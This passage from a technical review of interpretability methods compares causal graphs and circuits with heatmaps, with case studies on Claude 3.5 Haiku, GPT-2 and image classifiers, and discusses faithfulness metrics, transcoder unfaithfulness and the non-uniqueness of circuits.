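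At every layer examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were, which means that many active channels had little effect on the answer. Removing 2 per cent of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely associated with black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, groups found from contributions were better targets for removal than groups found from activations. This is good evidence that contributions identify units the classifier needs. However, the method analyses each layer separately, so it doesn't show how the units influence each other.

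In a small enough network, one can list every path between channels. Liu and colleagues did this for a model of cells in a mouse's retina, which has 16 channels in each of its two hidden layers and so 256 paths to each output cell. During one burst of firing, just three paths together matched the pattern of light the cell was responding to, with a correlation of 0.95. Inhibiting paths became active just as the exciting paths peaked, which suggests that they sharpen the burst rather than constantly damp the cell. The model's predicted firing rate for this cell had a correlation of only 0.57 with the recorded rate, so these paths explain the model better than they explain the real cell.

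### Through Texas to Austin

A language model could complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in at least two ways. It might have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin", or it might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A token heatmap would probably look the same in both cases.

The graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku contains both routes, and a heatmap would have merged them into one score for "Dallas". Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by suppressing one group of learned features at a time, setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group and the group that promotes "Austin", but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals in general. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the group for the word "capital" weakened the group that promotes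 capitals but left the Texas group active. When they directly suppressed the group that promotes capitals, the model stopped answering with a capital.

These separate effects are stronger evidence for two steps than the changed answer alone, because damage to a single memorised association could also change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues chose the groups and labels before measuring the effects, so they could not fit the groups and labels to the results. The swap from Texas to California, which made the model answer "Sacramento", also supports two steps. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but some needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because the features for those places fit less naturally into a circuit for state capitals.

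In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the 23 neurons that Arora and colleagues picked from their 257 fall into these groups:

| Group | Neurons | Top answer changed when steered? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Yes |
| State | 6 | No |
| Dallas | 2 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | Yes |

Grouping the neurons took some judgement, since one of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the neurons in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues steered each group with a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas group produced the capitals of other states, as in Claude, and the other changes also matched the groups' supposed roles.

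Steering the "state" group, unlike the other five, did not change the top answer, even though its neurons had enough attribution to enter the graph. The word "state" may be unnecessary once the model has "capital" and "Texas", or other neurons may carry the same information. Steering may also have changed the probabilities without changing which answer came first. The graph alone would have given no reason to expect this difference.

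Arora and colleagues then took the "say a capital" neuron with the highest attribution and steered it on 50 such questions, using factors from 0 to 2. On most of them, steering this neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This suggests that the model had already identified the state and needed a further step to turn it into a capital. Testing 50 questions also makes the result less dependent on the one prompt about Dallas.

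### Rough size and last digit

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph splits into two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. On this path, features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to one for that combination of endings, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

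A heatmap would mark 36 and 59 as important, which almost anyone could guess without it. If the model reads each number as a single token, the heatmap could not separate the last digit from the rest. Asking the model does not help either. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, but the graph for the "95" in that longer conversation contained the same two paths as before.

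Addition also provides a real example of a unit with opposing effects. When Claude completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with "27", features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering "9", but they also activate later features that use the 9 in the multiplication. In a heatmap explaining Claude's choice of "27" over "9", these two effects would partly cancel in the scores for "4" and "5". The graph shows them separately.

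### The same units on different prompts

The same node can appear in the graphs for very different prompts, because nodes are parts of the network or its replacement model. A heatmap scores the parts of a single input, so two heatmaps are hard to compare if their inputs have nothing in common.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in some academic citations. In one, the journal had started around 1960 and the volume number was 36, so the model had to predict 1995 as the publication year. When they replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but its effect through the features for the sum was strong enough to change the year, so a direct-effect score would have missed most of the feature's importance.

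They also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the parts of the graphs that looked independent of language, 20 were active on all three prompts, although only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The researchers then replaced the opposite features with synonym features found on an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. This required about six times the features' normal activation, so it is better evidence that the languages share this machinery than of how strongly the model normally relies on it. Heatmaps might have marked the words for "opposite" and "small" in each language, but could not have shown that the same units processed them.

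### Comparing a graph with heatmaps

Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues compared a causal graph with popular heatmap methods for explaining image classifiers in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2024). Their graph explains a class of images, such as white wolves, instead of a single photograph. Starting from the output for that class, they cut the connections from one unit in the last hidden layer and measured how the output changed over many images. If a statistical test found that the cut lowered the class's score, they kept the unit as critical. If the cut raised the score, they recorded the unit as harmful. They then moved back a layer, cut each unit's connections to the critical units they had just found, and continued this way towards the input.

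The set of critical units depended little on the details of the intervention. In 1,000 runs that weakened connections instead of cutting them, 98 to 100 per cent of the units that appeared in any run appeared in every run.

Ahmad and colleagues compared the graph with heatmaps by combining the responses of its critical units in the last convolutional layer into a map of important regions. They added slight noise to images and measured how much each explanation changed. The map from the graph changed least in every experiment, with handwritten digits, small colour images and four ImageNet classifiers.

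Some of that stability probably comes from the design of the test. The researchers estimated the graph beforehand from other images, so noise in a test image could change the units' responses but not which units were in the graph. The map also comes from the last convolutional layer, so it is coarse and smooths out small changes. Most of the competing methods score individual pixels. The comparison did not include Grad-CAM, the best-known method that uses the same layer.

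The graph had less of an advantage in the deletion test, which replaces image patches with their average colour, starting with the most important. On the digits and the small colour images, the graph's map did better than most of the heatmaps and about as well as the best one. On ImageNet, all the methods were broadly comparable. The test suggests that using a graph to decide where to look in a photograph brings little benefit, but it used only the map, so it did not check whether the graph's edges were right.

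Two further tests intervened on the units themselves, which a heatmap does not show. Masking less than 20 per cent of the critical units sharply reduced accuracy on the class in all four ImageNet classifiers. Even half of the critical units amounted to at most 3.8 per cent of a network's neurons, so the class depended on a small set of units in the graph. In a repair test, Ahmad and colleagues silenced harmful units and reported better accuracy on the class without retraining. This kind of repair could reduce accuracy on other classes. One of their classifiers mistook a white wolf for a malamute, and a unit that counts against wolves may be necessary for recognising malamutes.

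### Several circuits for one photograph

A single graph for a class can still mix different kinds of evidence. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) divide a network's response to one photograph into several circuits, each for one visual concept. They start from neurons that are unusually active on the photograph, counting a whole channel as one neuron in convolutional networks, and work forwards through the layers. They connect two neurons only if silencing the earlier one strongly reduces the later one's activation and the sets of images that most activate each neuron overlap more than average.

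For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. A heatmap for the class "scoreboard" could mark these regions, but would not show which of them the network processes separately. But some of the circuits may have little to do with the classification, because the method starts from whatever is active, whether or not it affects the answer.

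Together, the circuits do affect the network's answer. Over 100 photographs, ResNet-50's average logit was 17.17. It fell to 6.41 when Kwon and colleagues ablated the neurons in the circuits. Ablating the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 15.66, and ablating neurons outside the circuits lowered it to 16.12. The comparison probably overstates the circuits' importance somewhat, because ablating neurons chosen for their high activity takes more away from the network. Equally active neurons from outside the circuits would have been a fairer control.

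The method also sets every negative influence between neurons to zero, so its circuits cannot show one path inhibiting another. Requiring neurons to respond to similar images makes the circuits easier to read, but it removes strong connections between neurons that respond to dissimilar images. Both choices leave out some of the interactions that make a graph more informative than a heatmap.

Kwon and colleagues used the circuits to examine why ResNet-50 misclassified a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Ablating a circuit whose example images resembled soccer balls raised the schipperke logit, and so did doubling the activations in a circuit for the dog's features. A heatmap might have shown which part of the picture looked like a ball, but not which units to change.

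Thirty-three people also rated the circuits. On average, they scored them 3.65 out of five for relevance to the photograph and 4.0 for covering its different concepts, and over 90 per cent found the connections appropriate. These ratings measure whether the circuits seem plausible to people, not whether they are faithful to the network's computation.

### A shortcut that both methods find

Sometimes looking inside the network reveals nothing important that a heatmap would miss. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) trained a small classifier on pictures of cats and dogs, most of which contained a coloured square, usually red for cats and blue for dogs. The classifier was right on 96.5 per cent of similar pictures but 54 per cent when the colours were random, so it had learned to use the square's colour instead of the animal.

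The researchers sorted the network's activations at each of four layers into two or three clusters. A picture's path was the sequence of clusters it fell into. Three paths covered nearly all of the 10,000 pictures. One contained 4,578 pictures, all but two with a blue square, and another contained 4,572, all but five with a red one. The third contained 847 pictures, with a mixture of colours and about as many cats as dogs. The paths left little doubt that the network was sorting pictures by colour.

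Four gradient-based heatmap methods led to the same conclusion. On pictures with red or blue squares, almost all of the heat was inside the square rather than on the animal. The heatmaps also made this shortcut easier to find, because they needed only one picture at a time and no stored clusters.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe their paths as statistical correlations, without the causal guarantees of a neuron-level circuit, so the experiment does not compare heatmaps with a causal graph. A causal graph would have added little, however. The shortcut was especially easy to show with a heatmap because the square occupied its own pixels, well away from most of the legitimate evidence. The researchers had also planted the square themselves, so they knew what heat on it meant.

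A second experiment, on hair colour in photographs of celebrities, had no such square. The photographs on one path to "blond" mostly showed women in front of warm, earth-toned backgrounds, and included several people with brown hair whom the network had classified as blond. Heatmaps of misclassified photographs mostly showed scattered points on the face. The path was more useful because it suggested that the background's colour might be influencing the answer. But warm backgrounds and dark blond hair may simply occur together in these pictures, and a path made of correlations cannot separate the two explanations. Changing the background and running the network again could help tell them apart.

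## How faithful and complete are causal graphs?

The extra detail in a causal graph is useful only if it matches what the network does. Researchers test this in several ways, and a graph can do well on one test and badly on another. The names of the tests are also confusing, because "completeness" has three different meanings.

### Three meanings of completeness

| Where people use the word | What it requires | Best result |
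|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (the sum-to-output property) | The scores add up to the change in output | No difference between the two |
| Circuits | Ablating the circuit removes the behaviour | 0 |
| Attribution graphs | Influential nodes get no input from error nodes | 1 |

Ameisen and colleagues define the completeness of an attribution graph as the average share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

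A good result on one measure says nothing about the others. Take the earlier network that caps a total at 1, this time with two neurons as its inputs:

*y* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*)

When both neurons have an activation of 1, the output is 1 and integrated gradients gives each neuron 0.5, so the scores sum to the output. The graph has no error nodes because its nodes are the network's own neurons. But a circuit consisting of *a* alone gets the worst possible score on the ablation test, because *b* keeps the output at 1 when *a* is ablated.

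The reverse can also happen. Suppose a learned feature *f* and an error node *e* both have a value of 1, and

*y* = ReLU(*f* + *e* − 1)

Ablating *f* lowers the output from 1 to 0, so a circuit consisting of *f* passes the ablation test perfectly, even though half of the output's input comes from an error node, *e*. Gradient times input also fails here, because its scores for *f* and *e* add up to 2 when the output is only 1.

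In a stricter version of the ablation test for circuits, researchers remove the same units from the circuit and from the whole network, and repeat this with many different sets of units. If the circuit contains everything the network uses, each removal should reduce the performance of both equally. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) ran this test on a circuit for addition in which every answer is one too high. The two results rose and fell together but did not quite match, so the paper rates the circuit as only partially complete.

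Even a circuit that passes these tests may not be specific to the behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, from five language models. When the nodes were attention heads and whole MLP blocks and the scoring method was based on integrated gradients, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits. With RelP as the scoring method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits were largely made of the same MLP blocks, which the models need for almost everything.

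Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but they varied between examples. Typically, the neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 per cent of each circuit. A neuron graph for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the model handles similar prompts.

### How much of a graph comes from error nodes

Besides completeness, Ameisen and colleagues compute a replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. The rest starts at error nodes. They give both scores for two graphs of the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone":

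| Nodes | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One transcoder per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores are for single graphs, but cross-layer transcoders also did better on average over 260 prompts. The completeness scores are nearly equal, so path length probably explains much of the gap in replacement scores. If 80 per cent of the input is free of errors at each step, 64 per cent is left after two steps and 41 per cent after four. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with one transcoder per layer.

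Pruning lowers the scores further if one counts the deleted nodes as errors. For a prompt about an invented acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, while the graph produced by the default pruning had 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70.

Error nodes cause the most trouble on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request as harmful. This seriously limits the use of causal graphs in safety research, which often deals with deliberately disguised prompts.

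### Testing the replacement model

Without error nodes to correct it, the best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues included only prompts that the original had answered correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. They considered the more confident predictions uninteresting, and excluding them probably made the test harder. Because they also excluded prompts that the original got wrong, the test could not show whether the replacement makes the same mistakes.

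The transcoder in this test had an average reconstruction error of only about 11.5 per cent, but the errors build up from layer to layer.

Better predictions from the replacement do not guarantee better graphs. In a joint replication that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce, researchers from several laboratories, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement's output probabilities closer to the original's. The KL divergence, which measures the difference between them, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the average replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The researchers report that in many cases error nodes still prevented them from tracing the important circuits.

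*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* likewise finds that transcoders can reproduce each MLP's output well even when the resulting replacement model doesn't behave like the original. It argues that a good replacement should also respond to changes as the original does, which is a stricter standard than matching predictions.

### The same output from a different mechanism

Two programs can sort a list in different ways and always return the same result. A transcoder can likewise reproduce an MLP's outputs on its training data without working as the MLP does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note that Olah describes as very preliminary, gives an example. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

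*y*ᵢ = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + ReLU(−*x*ᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random lists learned this solution almost exactly. Olah then made 5 per cent of the training data copies of a single list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature, absent from the network, that recognised this list and produced the whole answer at once. Its training rewards using few features, and memorising the list let it use one feature instead of three.

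Changing one input can reveal the difference, as a simplified version of the memorised feature shows. Suppose the feature's activation is ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2), and it writes this activation to the first three outputs. On the list (1, 1, 1), both models return (1, 1, 1). If *x*₁ falls to 0.9, the original returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Each output depends on only one input in the original, but on all three in the transcoder.

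To fix this, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match both the MLP's output and how that output responds to small changes in the input. This removed the memorised feature in the toy model. Olah doesn't recommend matching the responses perfectly in real models, because superposition probably adds small, meaningless responses that a transcoder shouldn't copy.

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps. If unit A activates unit B and B activates unit C, a transcoder feature that detects A can write the contributions of both B and C directly, because it can write to every later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical network whose true circuit is known. The transcoder matched the network's behaviour but replaced its multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations.

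This matters for the Dallas question, where the claim is that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. A graph with a direct path from Dallas to Austin would be weak evidence against this step, because the transcoder could have skipped it. The Texas features that Lindsey and colleagues found are more trustworthy because changing them changed the original model's answer.

### Making the same change in both models

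A local replacement model matches the original model exactly on the prompt it was built for, so researchers can find differences between the two only by intervening on them. They have to intervene on the original as well because, as *DifFRACT* points out, an ablation in the local replacement model agrees with the graph by definition.

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the activations of later features changed in the original model. They compared these changes with the graph's scores for how strongly each feature influences the others. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. The influence scores also predicted the effect on the model's output better than direct edges or activation size did.

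This is fairly good evidence that the graphs identify which features affect each other, but weaker evidence about how. The comparison ignored signs, so an edge would count as correct even if the graph showed excitation where the network had inhibition. A rank correlation also doesn't test whether the effects are the right size.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the models as a whole. They changed one feature, made the corresponding change in the original model, and compared the resulting changes in the residual stream. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, or an angle of about 37 degrees between them. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular directions.

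The agreement worsened with each further layer. The sizes of the changes diverged more than their directions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model does not recalculate the normalisation. Larger transcoders did slightly worse, although they reconstruct activations better.

These results are compatible with the successful interventions on features such as Texas, because those interventions changed whole groups of features, often by large factors, and checked only whether the answer and a few other groups moved in the expected direction. A graph can pass such a test and still be wrong about most of its edges. A link between features a layer or two apart therefore deserves more trust than a long chain of small effects that nobody has tested.

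### How the kind of ablation changes the score

Circuits in the original network avoid the problems of a replacement model, but their faithfulness scores depend heavily on the ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same method. They then retested the circuit of 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues found for sentences like the one about Mary and John.

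In the original test, this circuit recovered 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's preference for the correct name. That test replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages, and treated the same head at different token positions as separate nodes. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score to well over 100 per cent for the typical prompt. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages generally lowered the score, as did ignoring token positions. Some combinations gave scores below zero, which means that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the correct one.

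Even with one method, the scores varied widely between prompts. The circuit matched the model on average, but not on many individual sentences. The middle half of the scores could span 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent. Scores this extreme can occur when the full model has almost no preference. If its lead for the correct name is 0.01 and the circuit's lead is 3, the circuit recovers 30,000 per cent.

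Some of these choices have a right answer. If a circuit consists of particular edges, for instance, researchers should test it by ablating edges. But the choice of replacement value changes which task is tested. Averages over similar sentences preserve the information that a name should come next, so mean ablation tests only whether the circuit can pick the right name. Zeros remove that information, so zero ablation also tests whether the circuit can produce a name at all.

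Miller and colleagues made the same point with tiny transformers compiled from short programs, so the correct algorithm was known. One of them computes the proportion of x's in the text so far. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so by that test the edge belongs in the circuit, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, so by that test the edge is unnecessary. Three automatic search methods had appeared to make mistakes on such networks, but they recovered the circuits perfectly once the reference circuits were defined using the same kind of ablation as the searches.

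In newer models too, a circuit's score can depend on what replaces the ablated activations. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits for completing the documentation of a Python function by replacing activations with those from an altered prompt. When it used average activations instead, circuits in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. The results suggest that scores become more sensitive to this choice as the test ablates more edges. If so, small circuits, which are the easiest to read, would have the least reliable scores.

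Some findings do not depend on the choice of ablation. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with averages instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions about which circuits were specific and which were consistent.

A circuit's score also depends on which connections the test leaves intact. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits for copying a sequence of tokens. Keeping all the outgoing edges of the circuit's nodes gave an accuracy up to 85 percentage points higher than keeping only the edges the search had selected. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges, so their scores may show that the nodes are sufficient without showing that the selected edges are. The edge experiment by Arora and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it ablated neurons rather than individual edges.

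### Circuits that do not make the model's mistakes

A circuit that explains a model should make the same mistakes as the model. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this with 100,000 sentences like the one about Mary and John. GPT-2 small chose the wrong one of the two names 884 times. The researchers measured how often each circuit made the same choice as the model, separately for the model's correct and incorrect answers.

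They tested the circuit of 26 heads and three circuits from automatic methods. One came from ACDC, one from EAP-IG, which ranks edges with integrated gradients, and one from Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep. With mean ablation, the results were:

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model was right | Agreement when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
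| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

A coin toss would have matched about half of the model's mistakes. The circuits matched fewer because they usually gave the correct name where the model gave the wrong one.

The usual faithfulness score barely reflects this failure because it averages over all prompts. Suppose a model scores the correct name 4 higher than the wrong one on 99 prompts and 1 lower on the hundredth. Its average lead for the correct name is 3.95. A circuit with a lead of 3.95 on every prompt has the same average and a faithfulness of 1, assuming that the lead is zero with everything ablated. But it gets the hundredth prompt right, so it doesn't explain the model's mistake. Since GPT-2 made mistakes on fewer than 1 per cent of the sentences, even a circuit that reproduced none of those mistakes could agree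 with the model more than 99 per cent of the time.

Faithfulness and agreement on mistakes can move in opposite directions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced activations with those from another prompt, the faithfulness of the 26 heads fell from 0.96 to 0.64, but their agreement on mistakes rose from 15.2 to 40.6 per cent. A high faithfulness score is therefore evidence that a circuit can do the task, but weak evidence that it does so in the same way as the model.

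The automatic methods in this experiment searched for circuits that matched the model's whole output distribution, including its mistakes, yet the circuits reproduced mistakes less well than correct answers. The rarity of mistakes does not fully explain this difference. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemma 2 was wrong on 38 per cent of the examples used to find the circuit, but a circuit with 1 per cent of the edges reproduced 80.3 per cent of the model's correct answers and only 54.4 per cent of its wrong ones. Giving mistakes half of the total weight in an ACDC search on the name task raised agreement on them from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

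A better objection is that mistakes are often close calls, which a small difference between the circuit and the model could reverse. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing the mistakes with correct answers that were equally close. This removed the gap for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, which reproduced 46.7 per cent of the close correct answers and 54.9 per cent of the mistakes, but not for any of the circuits for the name task. Some circuits for other tasks did not show the gap even without this adjustment. For example, one for completing Python documentation reproduced 69.4 per cent of the mistakes and 65.6 per cent of the correct answers.

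Zhang and colleagues also found some of what the 26-head circuit had left out. They added 63 nodes, each an attention head at a particular token position, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences. Agreement on mistakes rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. Adding random nodes of the same kind raised agreement on mistakes to at most 41.3 per cent. Making the circuit favour the wrong name in every sentence, with the same small loss of correct answers, raised agreement on mistakes to only 20.4 per cent.

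Many of the mistakes depended on the object in the sentence. In "gave a bone to", for example, information about the bone could interfere with the heads that normally stop the model from repeating the wrong name. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this information with information from a sentence about a snack, the larger circuit gave the correct name on 107 of the 137 sentences whose mistakes it had newly reproduced. The original circuit, which describes how GPT-2 picks the right name, leaves out this influence of the object.

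The result applies most directly to circuits meant to explain a whole task. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, and researchers can build one for either a right or a wrong answer. But a graph for a correct answer may not explain the model's failures on similar prompts.

### A failed attempt to explain GPT-2

Good scores on a selected task also don't guarantee a readable explanation of an ordinary prompt. David describes on the forum LessWrong how a small team tried to explain individual predictions by GPT-2 small with circuits of learned features. They used a 2024 method that takes features from sparse autoencoders at each layer and uses gradients to score the nodes and edges.

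They tried five prompts, such as "Copyright (C" and "Make America Great". For each, they checked which words were promoted by the feature with the largest effect on the prediction. The promoted words matched the model's most likely next word in only two cases, a closing bracket for the copyright notice and "question" for "To be or not to be, that is the". The steps before these two features were no clearer. For each feature, the team listed three strong influences from earlier layers. They could not tell what two of these influences meant, and the other responded to casual exclamations.

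David concludes that features from separate layers cannot be combined into a full explanation, and that cross-layer transcoders are probably necessary. Five prompts are too few to show this, and the standard was strict. On "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature promoted surnames that go with Michael, which at least partly accounts for "Jordan". On two other prompts, GPT-2's top prediction had a probability below 10 per cent, so there was no strong prediction to explain.

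The problem may also come from the gradients. The method multiplied activations by ordinary gradients, which had proved unreliable for the MLP layers of a larger version of GPT-2. Rerunning the same prompts and features with RelP would help distinguish errors in the features from errors in the edges. A cross-layer transcoder would probably give shorter and clearer graphs, but they might be clearer partly because they skip steps that GPT-2 takes.

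## What can a causal graph not show?

Better features and gradients would make causal graphs more accurate but would not remove all their limits. Two quite different graphs can both pass the usual tests for the same behavior. Most current graphs also don't show why information moved from one token to another, or which units mattered because they were inactive. Heatmaps share some of these limits and avoid others.

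### More than one circuit can fit

Meloux and colleagues use a small network to show that a perfectly faithful circuit may not be the only one. The network's input is either 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A alone gives the right output for both inputs when B is ablated, B alone does the same when A is ablated, and so do the two together. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle which one to pick, because A and B are the same size.

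A further intervention rules out a circuit made only of B. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the network output 1, but that circuit predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out a circuit made only of A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both units. It is obvious which interventions to try in this example, but in a language model, a second pathway may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

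Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence can determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations of small networks are identifiable. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could run every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly.

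Each circuit can be read as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR, in more than one way. For example, XOR can be built by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking whether either "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first" is true. A search for readings consistent with the neurons' activations found 45,543 in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

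Starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network did not give a unique answer either. The researchers copied activations from one input's run into another's and checked whether the output changed as it would if the network used that algorithm. They tried only two algorithms. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 different ways to match their steps to groups of neurons. So the kind of intervention that separates A from B in the simpler network was not enough to single out one explanation here.

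The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so the problem may be less severe in large models that have to use their neurons for many tasks. But in a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The disagreement is probably smaller than these totals suggest, because circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately.

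Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can change the settings of a search and see whether the result changes. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) did this for GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John, using 15,840 combinations of settings from published software. About half of the combinations produced a circuit. A typical pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their combined edges. About 48 per cent of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and 44 per cent placed it mainly in the late layers.

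Some of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 1,000 can share at most 1 per cent of their combined edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, 27 per cent of pairs still differed on whether the behaviour was mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Among random circuits, 38 per cent of pairs differed, so the searches found something real, but two analysts still could not be confident of agreeing. Mahale is concerned about the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, which is of little use if a second analyst with the same tools would contradict it.

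Different circuits can also be interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of copying a sequence of tokens, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits differed, even between repeated searches on tokens of similar frequency, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most of the circuits gave at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The same tests can detect a functional difference, as they did in small transformers that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules.

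Mahale's circuits, by contrast, agreed barely more often than chance in a test of what they compute. The results probably differ because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the tokens, while Mahale also changed how the search ablated edges and measured success. If so, repeating a search and keeping the edges that recur, as Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest, will remove random variation but not the effect of the chosen method.

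Whether uniqueness matters depends on what the graph is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that use different underlying quantities but give identical predictions. Someone who wants to change a model's answer can likewise use any circuit that correctly predicts the effects of the change. But claiming that the model works out "Texas" before "Austin" requires evidence that rules out other mechanisms. Heatmaps are not unique either, since each baseline gives different scores.

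### Structure in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

Meloux and colleagues argue that interpretability research often makes spurious discoveries. They gave BERT, an early language model, random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also cite studies in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in random transformers, and others that found circuits in random networks.

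Their remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and compute

*p* = (1 + *k*) ÷ (*B* + 1)

where *B* is the number of random copies and *k* is the number that score at least as well as the trained network. With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

They applied this test to probes, simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. At every layer of the trained BERT, sentiment probes did better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. Part-of-speech probes passed the test only in the middle layers.

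A probe can correctly detect sentiment in a random network because a word like "awful" carries information about sentiment, and some of that information survives a pass through random layers. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network learned to compute sentiment. Similarly, untrained networks produced plausible gene rankings because much of the information was already in the input.

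These experiments were on probes, and testing a causal graph by intervention gives stronger evidence of a learned mechanism. A random network does not answer "Austin", so nobody could make it answer "Sacramento" by replacing Texas with California. But this evidence covers only the groups of units that researchers intervene on. The other nodes in a graph often rest on labels that seem to make sense, which is weak evidence of a learned mechanism because random transformers also have sensible-looking features.

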